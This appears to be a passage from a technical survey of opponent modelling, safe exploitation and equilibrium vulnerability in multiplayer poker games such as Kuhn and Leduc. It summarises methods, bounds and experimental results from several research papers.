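FMAP considers every decision an opponent could face, which becomes slow in larger games. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, introduce two faster methods. They also replace the goal of finding the opponent's exact strategy with the easier goal of finding one that would always produce the same observations. The player cannot distinguish between such strategies but doesn't need to, because they have the same best responses. For instance, if an opponent always bets with the king, a model can be wrong about what that opponent would do after checking with it, and the best response will be the same.

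One method, SLME, starts with a library of plausible strategies. It assumes that the opponent picks one of them before each hand, with fixed probabilities, and it estimates those probabilities. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it would learn to give A, B and C equal weight instead of settling on A. The other method, OISR, needs no library. It estimates the opponent's probabilities only at decisions that could have come up in the hands so far, and keeps the prior values at all other decisions.

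Nguyen and colleagues tested both on a negotiation game and on two-player Leduc poker, in which each player has 468 information sets. They measured how much a player loses by responding to the model instead of the opponent's true strategy. On their scale, 0 is a perfect response, and 1 is the result of assuming the opponent chooses every action with equal probability.

When the opponent's strategy was a mixture of strategies from the 48 in the Leduc library, SLME brought the loss below 0.01 within 110 hands. When the opponent's strategy lay outside the library, SLME did no better than assuming random play. Against such opponents, the average loss over 4,680 hands was 0.49 for OISR and 0.54 for FMAP. When OISR had 46,800 hands of random play to learn from, its loss fell to 0.058. Averaged over Leduc poker and a small version of the negotiation game, OISR reached its estimates 269 times as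 fast as FMAP when the player acted first and 32 times as fast when the player acted second.

A player who always makes the most profitable move may never see how the opponent reacts to other moves, but trying them costs money. When Nguyen and colleagues made OISR act at random 10% of the time, its average loss against opponents outside the library rose from 0.49 to 1.4. Within 4,680 hands, the extra information did not make up for the losses from random play.

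### Learning to adapt without an explicit model

AlphaExploitem, the program by Murgoci and colleagues, uses a neural network that reads the cards and actions from earlier hands against the same opponent and learns through trial and error how to use them. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and fixed strategies with deliberate flaws. The program has no list of possible strategies and performs no Bayesian calculation, but its training opponents play much the same role as a prior, since they determine which habits the network learns to recognise.

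Murgoci and colleagues tested the program with its record of earlier hands and then with the record hidden. Its winnings, in big blinds per hand, were:

| Game | Record | Flawed opponents from training | New opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Available | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Kuhn | Hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Leduc | Available | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Leduc | Hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |

In Leduc poker, the record doubled the program's winnings, even against opponents it had never played. The gain against new Kuhn opponents was smaller, partly because one of them plays an equilibrium strategy and leaves nothing to exploit. All but one of the test opponents were simple caricatures that never changed, and the exception switched between wild and timid play every 50 hands.

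Of these methods, only the 2022 program faced more than one opponent at a time:

| Method | How it represents an opponent | Test games | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganzfried and colleagues' program | Average of random samples | Kuhn poker | 3 |
| FMAP | Most probable strategy | Kuhn poker | 2 |
| SLME | Mixture from a library | Leduc poker, negotiation | 2 |
| OISR | Most probable strategy, using observed hands | Leduc poker, negotiation | 2 |
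| AlphaExploitem | Record of hands read by a neural network | Kuhn and Leduc poker | 2 |

FMAP does not extend easily to several unknown opponents, because the chance of seeing a particular hand then depends on their probabilities multiplied together. Ganzfried notes that the problem loses the structure that makes it easy to solve, and Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same complication for their own methods. The search can settle on an explanation that is better than any similar one but not the best overall.

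### How exploiting others exposes the exploiter

The usual objection to best responses is that they are easy to beat. In two-player Kuhn poker, a player who bets every jack and king, and folds to any bet unless holding the king, wins 1/4 of a chip per hand from the nit. But an opponent who knows this strategy can win 5/12 of a chip per hand against it, mainly by calling the bluffs. A player can therefore lose more than they hoped to win if they mistake a stronger opponent for a nit, or if the nit changes strategy.

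*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines *safe exploitation* as trying to profit from the opponent's mistakes while still averaging at least the value of the game. For large games, where players only have approximate equilibrium strategies, the paper proposes guaranteeing the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy instead.

A player can limit the risk with a *restricted Nash response*, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible, knowing that the player is trying to exploit the model (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*). At p = 0 the player uses an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 a best response to the model. Values in between can reduce the player's exploitability, which is how much more than the game's value an ideal opponent could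 win, by a larger proportion than they reduce profit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against one opponent in Leduc poker, p = 1/2 captured 46% of the best response's profit with only 6% of its exploitability.

Before using a new strategy, their program also calculates the most that any opponent could win from it and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a chosen budget. A wrong model can then reduce the profit but cannot push the expected loss past the budget. Against 24 scripted Leduc opponents, every strategy the program used passed this test. A simpler method, which used the same model but switched at random between the equilibrium strategy and a full best response, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6.

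Another approach sets the budget from past results. Milec and colleagues describe a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm under which a player tracks the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount. The rule does not help against the nit, because equilibrium play wins nothing from the nit on average, so a player who starts with it never builds up a profit to risk. To exploit the nit, the player has to accept some chance of averaging less than the value of the game.

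Hidden cards also limit how far a cautious player can justify exploiting an opponent. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses simulated opponents to estimate how much of the available safe profit the evidence can support. For a typical simulated opponent, public actions alone supported about three-quarters of that profit, and adding the cards shown at showdowns raised this to about 90%.

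### Why the guarantee does not extend to three players

All these safety guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games. So is the looser one in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), which only requires that exploiting an opponent not make a player more exploitable. In such a game, the player loses whatever the opponent gains, so a program can find its own worst result by calculating the opponent's best response. Li and Huang's paper on refining strategies during a hand identifies this as the step that fails with three players, because an opponent's best response may take money from the other opponent instead.

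To find the worst result at a three-player table, a program has to consider what both opponents could do together. Its security level is the most it could guarantee against them, and in some small versions of Leduc poker that is little better than the result of folding every hand. A budget measured from that level would allow almost any strategy.

The rule about risking past profits fails for a related reason. In a two-player game, the profit from one player's mistake always goes to the other. In the mismatched version of three-player Kuhn poker, the second player loses 1/96 of a chip per hand by calling with queens that can never win, and all of it goes to the third player. The first player, who is also using an equilibrium strategy, gains nothing from the mistake and so has no profit to risk.

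Ganzfried suggests using safe equilibrium as a multiplayer version of restricted Nash response. The player has a model of each opponent and assumes that the opponent follows it with some probability and otherwise plays a best response to everyone else. This makes the player less dependent on the models, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum result, since the opponents may do neither.

The failure also weakens the original objection. A player who stops playing the equilibrium to exploit an opponent gives up a guarantee in a two-player game, but not in a three-player game, where the equilibrium strategy has none. Exploiting opponents is still risky, but assuming that they are in equilibrium is also risky.

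### What modelling can recover in three-player Kuhn poker

A better model directly helps the second player in the mismatched profile, who wrongly expects the third player to bluff with jacks. If everyone sees the cards at a showdown, they see the third player bluff with a queen about once every 14 hands on average. The second player can then stop calling with the queen and regain the lost 1/96, the most they can gain against these opponents.

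The first player could gain more in that profile by opening with every jack and queen, but cannot discover this while always checking. Ganzfried warns that playing a best response to the current model may not give a player the evidence needed to correct that model. The first player would have to experiment, and by the formulas of Szafron and colleagues, opening one time in ten when holding a jack loses at most 0.007 chips per hand against opponents playing an equilibrium from the known family.

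Exploiting the discovery would also make the first player exploitable. If the second player reacts by calling the opening bets with every king, the first player's average result drops from 1/16 to −13/48 chips per hand, or about −0.27.

Modelling opponents can therefore correct a mismatch between players' strategies, but it can't recover what a player loses to the others when all of them are in equilibrium. At one end of the known family, the second player never bets. At the other end, a second player who bluffs equally often with the jack and the queen bets a quarter of the time with each of those cards and always with the ace, or on 3/8 of all hands. A single bet rules out the player who never bets. If the two seemed equally likely at first, ten hands without a bet make that player about 110 times as likely as the bluffer. But the first player's only strategy in the family is already a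 best response to both. Even with perfect knowledge of the second player, the first player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand against the one who never bets and 1/32 against the bluffer.

A better model of an opponent can cause such a transfer. Suppose the second player bluffs with a quarter of jacks and no queens, and never calls with a queen, while the third player bluffs only with queens. The three players' payoffs are −1/48, −1/48 and 1/24. A second player who has already bet some of their jacks is less likely to hold one after checking, so a third player who bluffs with a queen faces stronger cards than usual. A third player who notices this can bluff with jacks instead and earn an extra 1/96 per hand. The second player's payoff stays the same, so the extra money comes from the first player, who now loses 1/32. The three strategies can then form an equilibrium, in which the first player has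 no better reply.

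## How much the choice of equilibrium matters in poker

In three-player Kuhn poker, the first player can lose an extra 1/96 of a chip per hand, about one chip per hundred hands, depending on which equilibrium the other two follow. If losses like this occurred only in small or specially constructed games, the disagreement about optimal play would matter little in practice. MacQueen and Wright offer some hope of this by suggesting that multiplayer poker, as skilled players play it, is close to a collection of two-player games, in which equilibrium strategies are much safer.

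### Vulnerability

MacQueen and Wright measure the danger by a strategy's *vulnerability*, which is how far its payoff can fall when the other players switch to different strategies. Let σ be a strategy profile and T the set of strategies that the others might use instead. Player i's vulnerability is

Vulᵢ(σ, T) = uᵢ(σ) − min over τ₋ᵢ in T of uᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ).

The best-response gap instead measures what a player could gain by changing their own strategy. In the majority game, where the odd one out loses 1, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium with a gap of zero, but each player's vulnerability is 1 because both opponents could switch to choosing 1. If all three toss coins, the gap is again zero and each player's vulnerability is 1/2. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero vulnerability.

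The answer depends on whether T includes every possible strategy or only those that reasonable opponents would use, such as strategies learned in self-play.

### Games that split into two-player contests

In a *polymatrix game*, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, must use the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the two players' payoffs in each of these games always add to a fixed number, the whole game is a *constant-sum polymatrix game*.

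There is a simple way to show that a three-player game does not split like this. Fix one player's strategy and let each opponent choose between two strategies, a and b. In a game that splits, the player's payoff is one amount that depends on the first opponent plus another that depends on the second, so

u(a, a) + u(b, b) = u(a, b) + u(b, a).

The majority game fails this test. A player who chooses 0 gets 0 if both opponents choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1, for a total of −1. If the opponents choose different numbers, the player gets 1/2 whichever opponent chooses 0, for a total of 1 over the two cases.

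One problem with self-play is that players who trained together lose their coordination when they move to new tables. Splitting makes this loss harmless, because in a constant-sum polymatrix game a player's average result depends only on how each opponent plays on average, not on whether the opponents' moves are correlated. The separate strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

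### Why splitting is not enough

MacQueen and Wright use a game called Offense-Defense to show that an equilibrium strategy can still be vulnerable in a game that splits perfectly. Player A can relax or defend. B and C can each attack A or attack each other. The pairwise games work as follows:

- Anyone who attacks A takes 1 from A if A is relaxing and nothing if A is defending.
- If B attacks C while C is attacking A, B takes 1 from C, and the same holds with B and C reversed. Otherwise nothing passes between B and C.

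The total payoffs in four of the possible cases are:

| A | B | C | Payoffs of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxes | Attacks C | Attacks B | 0, 0, 0 |
| Relaxes | Attacks A | Attacks B | −1, 0, 1 |
| Relaxes | Attacks A | Attacks A | −2, 1, 1 |
| Defends | Attacks A | Attacks A | 0, 0, 0 |

The first row is an equilibrium because A gains nothing by defending, and if B alone turns on A, B wins 1 from A but loses 1 to C. B can thus move money from A to C at no cost, much as the second player can in Kuhn poker. If B and C both turn on A, however, A loses 2, so A's vulnerability is 2, even though defending would have cost A nothing and guaranteed a payoff of zero.

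The equilibrium of the whole game is not an equilibrium of each pairwise game. In the contest between A and B alone, B should attack A. Only the threat from C prevents this, and that threat disappears when C also changes strategy.

### The bound on vulnerability

MacQueen and Wright call a profile *γ-subgame stable* if no player could gain more than γ in any pairwise game by changing strategy. ("Subgame" here means a pairwise game, not the rest of a hand.) The equilibrium in the first row of the table has γ = 1.

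In a constant-sum game between two players, whatever one gains the other loses. If an opponent can gain at most γ by changing strategy, the player can lose at most γ to that opponent. The losses to different opponents add up, so with n players the total is at most (n − 1)γ. In Offense-Defense the bound is 2 × 1 = 2, which is the amount A can lose.

Most games do not split perfectly, but a splitting game may come close. Suppose that some constant-sum polymatrix game gives every player a payoff within δ of the real one, whatever the players do. The approximation may be wrong by δ about the player's normal payoff and by another δ about the worst case. This gives the general bound:

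Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

The bound applies to strategies learned by any no-regret method, provided γ covers every profile in which self-play could end. A small δ means that the players' strategies interact mainly in pairs, and a small γ means that an equilibrium of the whole game is nearly an equilibrium between each pair of players. Both must be small for the bound to offer much protection.

### Poker as a whole does not split

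Three-player poker has one pot, and a bluff wins it only if both opponents fold, so the effect of one opponent's decision depends on the other's. If each pair of players settled a separate side bet instead, the game could split exactly into two-player games. Li and Huang confirm this for a small example in their paper on refining strategies during a hand.

They also prove that three-player Kuhn poker is far from splitting. They fix the third player's strategy and let each opponent choose between two complete plans. The third player's average payoffs are:

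| | Second player uses plan a | Second player uses plan b |
|---|---|---|
| First player uses plan a | 2 | −1.083 |
| First player uses plan b | −0.667 | 0.25 |

In a game that splits, the two diagonal sums would be equal. Here they are 2.25 and −1.75, a difference of 4. Changing each of the four payoffs by at most δ can close a difference of at most 4δ, so δ must be at least 1. The bound on vulnerability is then at least two chips per hand, which is almost useless to a player because nobody can lose more than two chips in a hand of Kuhn poker.

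But the calculation includes plans that no sensible player would use. MacQueen and Wright show how this matters with a game called Bad Card, in which one player gets a bad card and the other two get good ones. If the player with the bad card stays in, they lose 1 if either opponent calls and win 1 if both fold. This game fails the test for splitting because that player's payoffs add up to 0 over the two cases where the opponents act alike (−1 + 1), but −2 over the two cases where they act differently (−1 − 1). But folding a good card is always a mistake, and the game splits perfectly once players stop folding good cards.

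MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a second version of the bound that requires δ and γ to be small only for the strategies that players might learn in self-play, including combinations of strategies from separate training runs. This guarantee is narrower because it covers only opponents who use such strategies.

### Three-player Leduc poker

They tested this version on three-player Leduc poker, the test game with two betting rounds, a shared card and, here, an eight-card deck. In the implementation they used, from the public game library OpenSpiel, the ante is one chip and a player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand.

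MacQueen and Wright ran CFR+ 900 times from different random starts to learn strategies, and divided the results into 30 groups of 30. Within each group, the strategies learned for the three seats can be combined in 27,000 ways. For each group, they then used a program to search for three pairwise games that would reproduce the payoffs. The program started with every pairwise payoff at zero and adjusted these values to reduce both the difference from the real payoffs and the amount players could gain by changing strategy in a pairwise game.

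| Measure, over the 30 groups | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| γ | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Bound divided by measured vulnerability | 1.89 | 2.51 | 3.05 |

With three players, the average values give a bound of

2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 chips per hand.

The largest vulnerability in a typical group was about 2.5 times smaller, or roughly 0.010. A player who brings a self-taught strategy to a table of other self-taught players can therefore expect to do at most about one chip per hundred hands worse than in training. The player antes 100 chips over those hands and may bet many more.

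The strategies varied noticeably between training runs, though the payoffs hardly changed. MacQueen and Wright compared how often each possible play of the game occurred under different runs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The two most different runs in a group differed by 0.22 on average.

The bound was certain to hold in this experiment because the program fitted the pairwise games to the same combinations that MacQueen and Wright used to measure vulnerability. The useful finding is how closely the fitted games matched the real payoffs. A stronger test would be to fit the games to some combinations and use them to predict the payoffs for the rest.

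The random starts may also have produced too narrow a range of opponents. CFR+ began with small random regrets, which made its first strategy random, but regrets from actual play soon outweighed them. *Preference-CFR* (2024) reports that in two-player Kuhn poker, ordinary CFR always reached the equilibrium that bluffs with a jack a fifth of the time, wherever it started. Leal found that other algorithms reach other equilibria, so opponents trained by a different method might be more dangerous than those from another run of CFR+.

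### How close self-play came to equilibrium

The experiment also showed that self-play can get closer to equilibrium in three-player Leduc poker than an earlier result had suggested. In 2010, Abou Risk and Szafron ran CFR for 100 million rounds and obtained strategies with a best-response gap of 0.130. MacQueen and Wright ran it 30 times for only 10,000 rounds each and never found a gap above 0.017. With CFR+, every gap was 0.013 or less after 1,000 rounds. MacQueen and Wright do not explain why the earlier figure was so much higher.

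Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, have since reduced the gap to about 0.0000012 with a newer variant of CFR. In 2023, the learned strategies had gaps about as large as their vulnerability to one another, so the remaining losses might have come from unfinished training rather than from different equilibria. The experiment can now be repeated with nearly exact equilibria, which would separate the two causes.

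A strategy with a small gap is not necessarily safe. A's equilibrium strategy in Offense-Defense has a gap of zero but a vulnerability of 2. Self-play also does not always come this close to equilibrium, as CFR's later decline in Ganzfried's five-card Kuhn game shows.

### A game where separate training fails

For contrast, MacQueen and Wright repeated the experiment on a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deal is A or B with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. That player sends one of two signals, and the other two players each guess the deal. Everyone gets 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

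The players can succeed every time if they agree on what the signals mean. Across 30 training runs, some groups learned one meaning and others learned the opposite. A player who joined a group with the other convention got 0 instead of 1, the largest possible loss.

Because of this failure, the program that fitted the games could do no better than predict a payoff of 0.5 in every case, so δ was 0.5 and γ was about 0. The bound was therefore 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the measured vulnerability. In Leduc poker, however, players from separate training runs do not need a shared code to do well.

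### The transfer in Kuhn poker

The known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker give another estimate of how much the choice of equilibrium matters. Suppose that all three players use strategies from the family that Szafron and colleagues found, but not necessarily from the same equilibrium. Their payoff formulas give the most that each player can lose when the others change:

| Seat | Highest equilibrium payoff | Lowest payoff against the family | Vulnerability |
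|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1/48 | −1/32 | 1/96 |
| Second | −1/48 | −1/32 | 1/96 |
| Third | 5/96 | 1/24 | 1/96 |

A loss of 1/96 of a chip (about 0.0104) is almost the same as the vulnerability in Leduc poker. But a player can lose at most two chips in a hand of Kuhn poker, compared with 13 in Leduc, so a loss of this size is over six times as large relative to the maximum loss.

An effect of 1/96 of a chip is only about 1% of the ante, but it is half of the first player's smallest equilibrium loss and a quarter of the third player's smallest equilibrium win. Small edges also matter in competition. In the 2018 tournament of three-player Kuhn programs, the winner averaged only about 0.004 chips per hand more than the runner-up. Changing seats after each hand reduces the 1/96-chip effect to at most 1/288 of a chip per hand, as long as the opponents' bluffing habits are fixed.

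The choice of equilibrium can matter about as much with only two players. In two-player Kuhn poker, Leal compared equilibrium strategies from two algorithms and found a difference of 0.018 in how well they performed against opponents who deviated from equilibrium. Such differences appear only when an opponent makes a mistake, and both strategies still guarantee the value of the game. But with three players, the first player can lose the extra 1/96 even when everyone plays a best response.

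Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in larger games. The equilibria Billingham computed for Kuhn poker have more similar payoffs as the deck grows, and Li and Huang's refinements during a hand did harm far less often in Leduc poker than in Kuhn. Neither result measures vulnerability directly, and Leduc is still far smaller than Texas hold'em.

### Human and hostile opponents

A strategy with low vulnerability to other self-taught players may still be vulnerable to other kinds of opponents. MacQueen and Wright give the example of DORA, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy through self-play. It did well against copies of itself but poorly against programs designed to play like humans.

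In Kuhn poker, ordinary habits are enough to cause a much larger loss than the transfer between equilibria. The first player follows the same strategy in every known equilibrium, always checking and then folding the jack and queen to any bet. With a king, they fold to the third player's bet, and call the second player's bet half the time if the third has folded. Suppose that the second player bets every ace and nothing else. The third bets every jack, queen and ace when both opponents have checked, checks every king, and folds to the second player's bets. The first player's results over the 24 deals are:

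| First player's card | Total over six deals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −6 | Always loses the ante |
| Queen | −6 | Always loses the ante |
| King | −7 | Folds to bluffs and sometimes calls an ace |
| Ace | 16 | Wins the antes and four extra chips from bluffs |

The total is −3, or −1/8 of a chip per hand. The first player loses at most 1/32 in equilibrium, so these opponents make the loss at least four times as large. Compared with the best equilibrium payoff of −1/48, the first player loses an extra 5/48, which is ten times the effect of switching between equilibria. Neither opponent needs to be hostile or to know what the other is doing. One bets the best card, and the other bluffs too often after everyone else has checked.

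The first player could recover some of the money by calling more often with the king. A different strategy would also have limited the losses from the start. The results of Farina and colleagues imply that the first player can guarantee losing no more than 0.038 chips per hand, even if the opponents coordinate.

Their results also give a minimum for vulnerability to hostile opponents in Leduc poker. In a version with four ranks and one raise per round, no strategy can guarantee an average result better than −12.3 chips per hundred hands over the three seats. An equilibrium averages zero over those seats, so its average vulnerability must be at least 12.3. That is much larger than the one chip per hundred hands in the self-play experiment, although the rules differ slightly.

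MacQueen and Wright's definition assumes that opponents do not coordinate their strategies. This assumption makes no difference when the opponents may use any strategy because, as in the majority game, opponents who know the player's strategy do not need a shared coin. Opponents could do more harm by telling each other their cards, but neither calculation includes this possibility.

Opponents may also care about which player they hurt. In Billingham's game with a five-chip pot, if the third player bluffs more than a fifth of the time with a jack, the first player can choose which opponent to hurt, although targeting the second player usually reduces the first player's own winnings. Self-play against copies that care only about their own winnings does little to prepare a player for an opponent willing to win less in order to hurt a particular player.

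### Does the result extend to Texas hold'em?

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works well in multiplayer Texas hold'em because good players, whether professionals or programs, stay in a part of the game where both δ and γ are small. Pluribus's success fits this explanation, but the program might also have won because the professionals made mistakes that benefited it.

No published work since 2023 appears to have tested the conjecture on hold'em. Li and Huang's finding about Kuhn poker shows that a small multiplayer poker game can be far from splitting when all strategies are considered, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns only good players. Their near-exact solution of Leduc poker doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true either, because it concerns the best-response gap.

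Hold'em also differs from Leduc in ways that could raise vulnerability. It has more betting rounds and often more players, and the factor n − 1 in the bound rises from 2 with three players to 5 with six. Games for money usually have a house fee, which makes the players' total winnings depend on how they play, so the game can't be split exactly into constant-sum contests. In Leduc poker with a fee of 5% of the pot, Li and Huang found that refining one player's strategy changed their total winnings by up to 0.0076 antes per hand, almost as much as the average δ in the earlier experiment.

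Researchers could measure vulnerability in hold'em directly by training several programs separately and playing them against each other in mixed groups. The programs should differ in their algorithms, sets of bet sizes and random starts. With random seats and no fee, six copies of one program average zero, so any average loss at a mixed table shows how much the program loses by facing unfamiliar opponents. Testing many combinations would estimate the worst loss within that group of programs.

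This would take many hands but need not be expensive. Pluribus's result against five professionals had a standard error of 25 thousandths of a big blind after 10,000 hands. If results varied as much from hand to hand, reducing the standard error to one thousandth would take 625 times as many hands, or 6.25 million. Programs could play that many quickly if they used precomputed strategies and did no search during each hand. The precomputed strategy for Pluribus would have cost about $144 to produce in 2019, so ten of similar quality would have cost about $1,440.

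If the losses were small, that would answer the practical question for programs like these but not confirm the explanation. To confirm it, researchers would also have to fit pairwise games to some of the results and check whether those games predicted the rest. Professionals are harder to test because nobody can copy their strategies into a simulator, so researchers would need either very long matches or accurate models built from recorded hands.

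## When opponents can be modelled well enough to rely on

A player can best-respond to the opponents at the table only if their habits are visible to the player and last long enough to learn. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

Ge and colleagues work out when modelling opponents can guarantee a player even a modest result. This depends on how alike the opponents are and how fast they change.

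### Breaking even as a goal

A game is *symmetric* if any two players who swap strategies also swap payoffs. Poker becomes symmetric if the players draw seats at random before each hand. In a symmetric game with n players, an *equal share* is an average payoff of at least 1/n of the total. Without a house fee, an equal share in poker means at least breaking even.

That is a low standard for a professional, but with three or more players an equilibrium strategy may not meet it if the opponents follow a different equilibrium.

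Ge and colleagues compare four worst cases. Either the player or the opponents commit to a strategy first, and the opponents either may use different strategies or must all use the same one. The opponents randomise independently and try to hurt the player, who tries to earn as much as possible. The table gives the results for the majority game, where the odd one out loses 1 and the others win 1/2 each, and for the minority game, which reverses these payoffs:

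| Who commits first | Opponents' strategies | Player's average, majority game | Player's average, minority game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | May differ | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Opponents | May differ | 0 | −1/2 |
| Player | All the same | −1/2 | 0 |
| Opponents | All the same | 0 | 0 |

In every symmetric zero-sum game, if the opponents all use the same strategy and the player can reply to it, the most the player can guarantee is zero. The player can get zero by copying the opponents, because symmetry then gives all n players equal payoffs. The opponents can hold the player to zero by using the strategy from a symmetric equilibrium, which Nash proved always exists.

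If the opponents don't all use the same strategy, even knowing their strategies perfectly may not help a player. In the minority game, for example, a player cannot avoid losing when one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1.

The player must also be able to respond to the opponents' strategies. In the majority game, two opponents can hold a player with a fixed strategy to the security level of −1/2 by choosing the same number. So no fixed strategy guarantees an equal share in every symmetric zero-sum game, even when all the opponents play alike.

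Some games do have such a strategy. Tossing a coin works in the minority game, and in three-player Guts the equilibrium threshold breaks even or better against any two opponents who share a strategy. The theorem shows that a player can't count on finding one, but it doesn't show whether Texas hold'em is more like Guts or the majority game.

### Opponents from a large card room

Ge and colleagues show that differences between opponents' strategies hardly matter in a large enough card room. Suppose N people play there and a random draw decides who sits together. Their *average strategy* is to pick one of the N people at random and play as that person would. Facing n − 1 random opponents is then almost the same as facing n − 1 opponents who all use the average strategy. The only difference is that a real draw never seats the same person twice, while several copies of the average strategy may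 imitate the same person.

Such repeats are rare in a large room. If no payoff is larger than 1 in either direction, the player's expected payoffs in the two situations differ by at most

2(n − 2)²/N.

For six players this is 32/N, or 0.32 in a room of 100 people and 0.0032 in a room of 10,000.

The majority game shows how much individuals can differ from the average strategy. Suppose half the people in the room always choose 0 and the other half always choose 1. The average strategy is to choose each number with probability 1/2, even though nobody randomises. A player who chooses 0 against two opponents drawn at random from the room earns an average of 1/(2(N − 1)), which is about 0.005 when N is 100. They would earn an average of exactly zero against two people who toss coins.

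A large room also helps keep opponents' average play stable, because one player has little influence on it. The player needs only one model, built from every opponent's play.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee for poker than it seems to. If each player at a six-player table has 100 big blinds, one player can win up to 500 in a hand, so a payoff of 1 on the formula's scale equals 500 big blinds. The limit on the error is then 16,000/N big blinds per hand. In a room of 10,000 people, the limit is 1.6, far more than the estimated 0.048 by which Pluribus beat professionals. It falls below 0.048 only with more than 330,000 people. The true error is probably far smaller, since most pots are small and the formula assumes the largest possible effect every time. But the theorem alone does not show that a card room of ordinary size is close enough to a group of identical opponents.

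It also assumes that players are seated at random. Players who choose their own tables, especially strong players looking for weak opponents, do not face a random sample of the players in the room.

### The same five opponents all night

If nobody leaves the table, the player faces the same five opponents in every hand. Setting N to 5 in the formula gives a limit of 6.4, which is uninformative because two payoffs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

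A player who models only the opponents' average strategy can underestimate or overestimate their own payoff. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, their average is a fair coin, so the player expects to break even in both the majority game and the minority game. The player actually wins 1/2 every round in the majority game and loses 1/2 in the minority game.

Modelling each opponent separately corrects the prediction but does not recover the loss in the minority game. Something similar can happen in three-player Kuhn poker. Two players who favour each other when choosing among equilibria can take 1/288 of a chip per hand from the third, who has no better reply.

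The same five people can also watch the player and adjust together, whereas an opponent in a large room who learns how to beat a player may not meet that player again for weeks. If the five are modelling the player too, every change the player makes gives them a reason to change as well.

A fixed table helps with modelling because the player sees much more of each opponent. The player therefore knows most about individual opponents in the situation where the equal-share theorem offers no protection.

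### How fast a player can learn

Ge and colleagues also prove how quickly a player can approach an equal share when all the opponents use the same strategy. If that strategy never changes, the player can use *Hedge*, an algorithm that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. After T rounds, the player's average falls short of the best response by at most a constant times

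√(log A / T),

where A is the number of actions. (The full formula also includes the small probability that the guarantee fails.) Playing four times as many rounds halves the shortfall. The number of actions matters much less. Going from two actions to 65,536, the number of complete plans each player has in three-player Kuhn poker, raises the limit at most fourfold.

This result is less encouraging for poker than it sounds, because in the theorem the player sees every action the opponents take. If an "action" is a complete plan for a hand of poker, the player would have to see what each opponent would have done with every card after every bet. A real player sees only one line of play per hand, and often doesn't see the opponents' cards.

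If the opponents change slowly, old rounds become misleading, so Ge and colleagues use an algorithm that runs copies of Hedge over many stretches of time and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done well. Let v be the largest change in any action's payoff from one round to the next, averaged over all rounds. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the player falls short of always best-responding by at most the cube root of v. Opponents must therefore change eight times as slowly to halve this limit.

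When opponents change strategy faster, the player may do better to copy whatever one particular opponent played in the previous round. Copying earns exactly zero on average against opponents whose strategies don't change, so the player loses only because the copy is one round out of date. In a long match, this loss is at most about v per round. If v is 0.001, its cube root is 0.1, so the loss from learning could be up to about a hundred times the loss from copying. Learning is better only if the best response would earn enough to make up the difference. Ge and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than either limit.

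Suppose that both opponents in the majority game keep alternating between ten rounds of 0 and ten rounds of 1. A player who copies their previous choice loses 1 at each switch and nothing in between, an average loss of 0.1 per round. In a long match, a player who gives all past rounds equal weight sees that both numbers have done about equally well, so this player chooses almost at random and loses about 1/2 per round.

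Copying in poker means copying a whole strategy rather than a single bet. A player who copies the average player in a large card room will roughly break even before the room's fee. This may be a useful fallback for someone whose models of opponents keep going out of date, but it gives no protection against a few opponents who differ from one another.

### Two games in which self-play fails

Ge and colleagues compared their approach with three kinds of self-play, against opponents who all used the same fixed strategy. The first kind started from scratch, as Pluribus did. The second started from the opponents' strategy, and the third did too but also kept pulling the learner back towards it.

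In the majority game, the opponents chose 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. Choosing 1 therefore earns about 0.01 per round, and choosing 0 loses about 0.01. Each method ran 100 times:

| Method | Settled on 0 (−0.01) | Settled on 1 (+0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | 48% |
| Self-play from the opponents' strategy | 48% | 52% |
| The same with the strongest pull back | 42% | 58% |
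| Hedge against the opponents | 0% | 100% |

Self-play settled on the losing number about half the time because a learner that plays against copies of itself gains nothing by switching from either number once all the copies agree on it. The opponents' strategy lies almost exactly between the two equilibria, so the learner reaches one or the other by chance. Ge and colleagues report the worse of the two results, −0.01, as self-play's payoff, but self-play roughly broke even when averaged over all its runs.

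The other game has 30 players, who each choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth of them choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise C beats B and B beats A. The 29 opponents chose A with probability 0.399, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.001. Hedge learned to choose B and won 1.00 per round. Every version of self-play learned to choose C and lost 12.67.

Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium, which is why self-play ends there. But the only player to choose C pays 1 to each of the dozen or so players who chose A, plus part of what the B players win.

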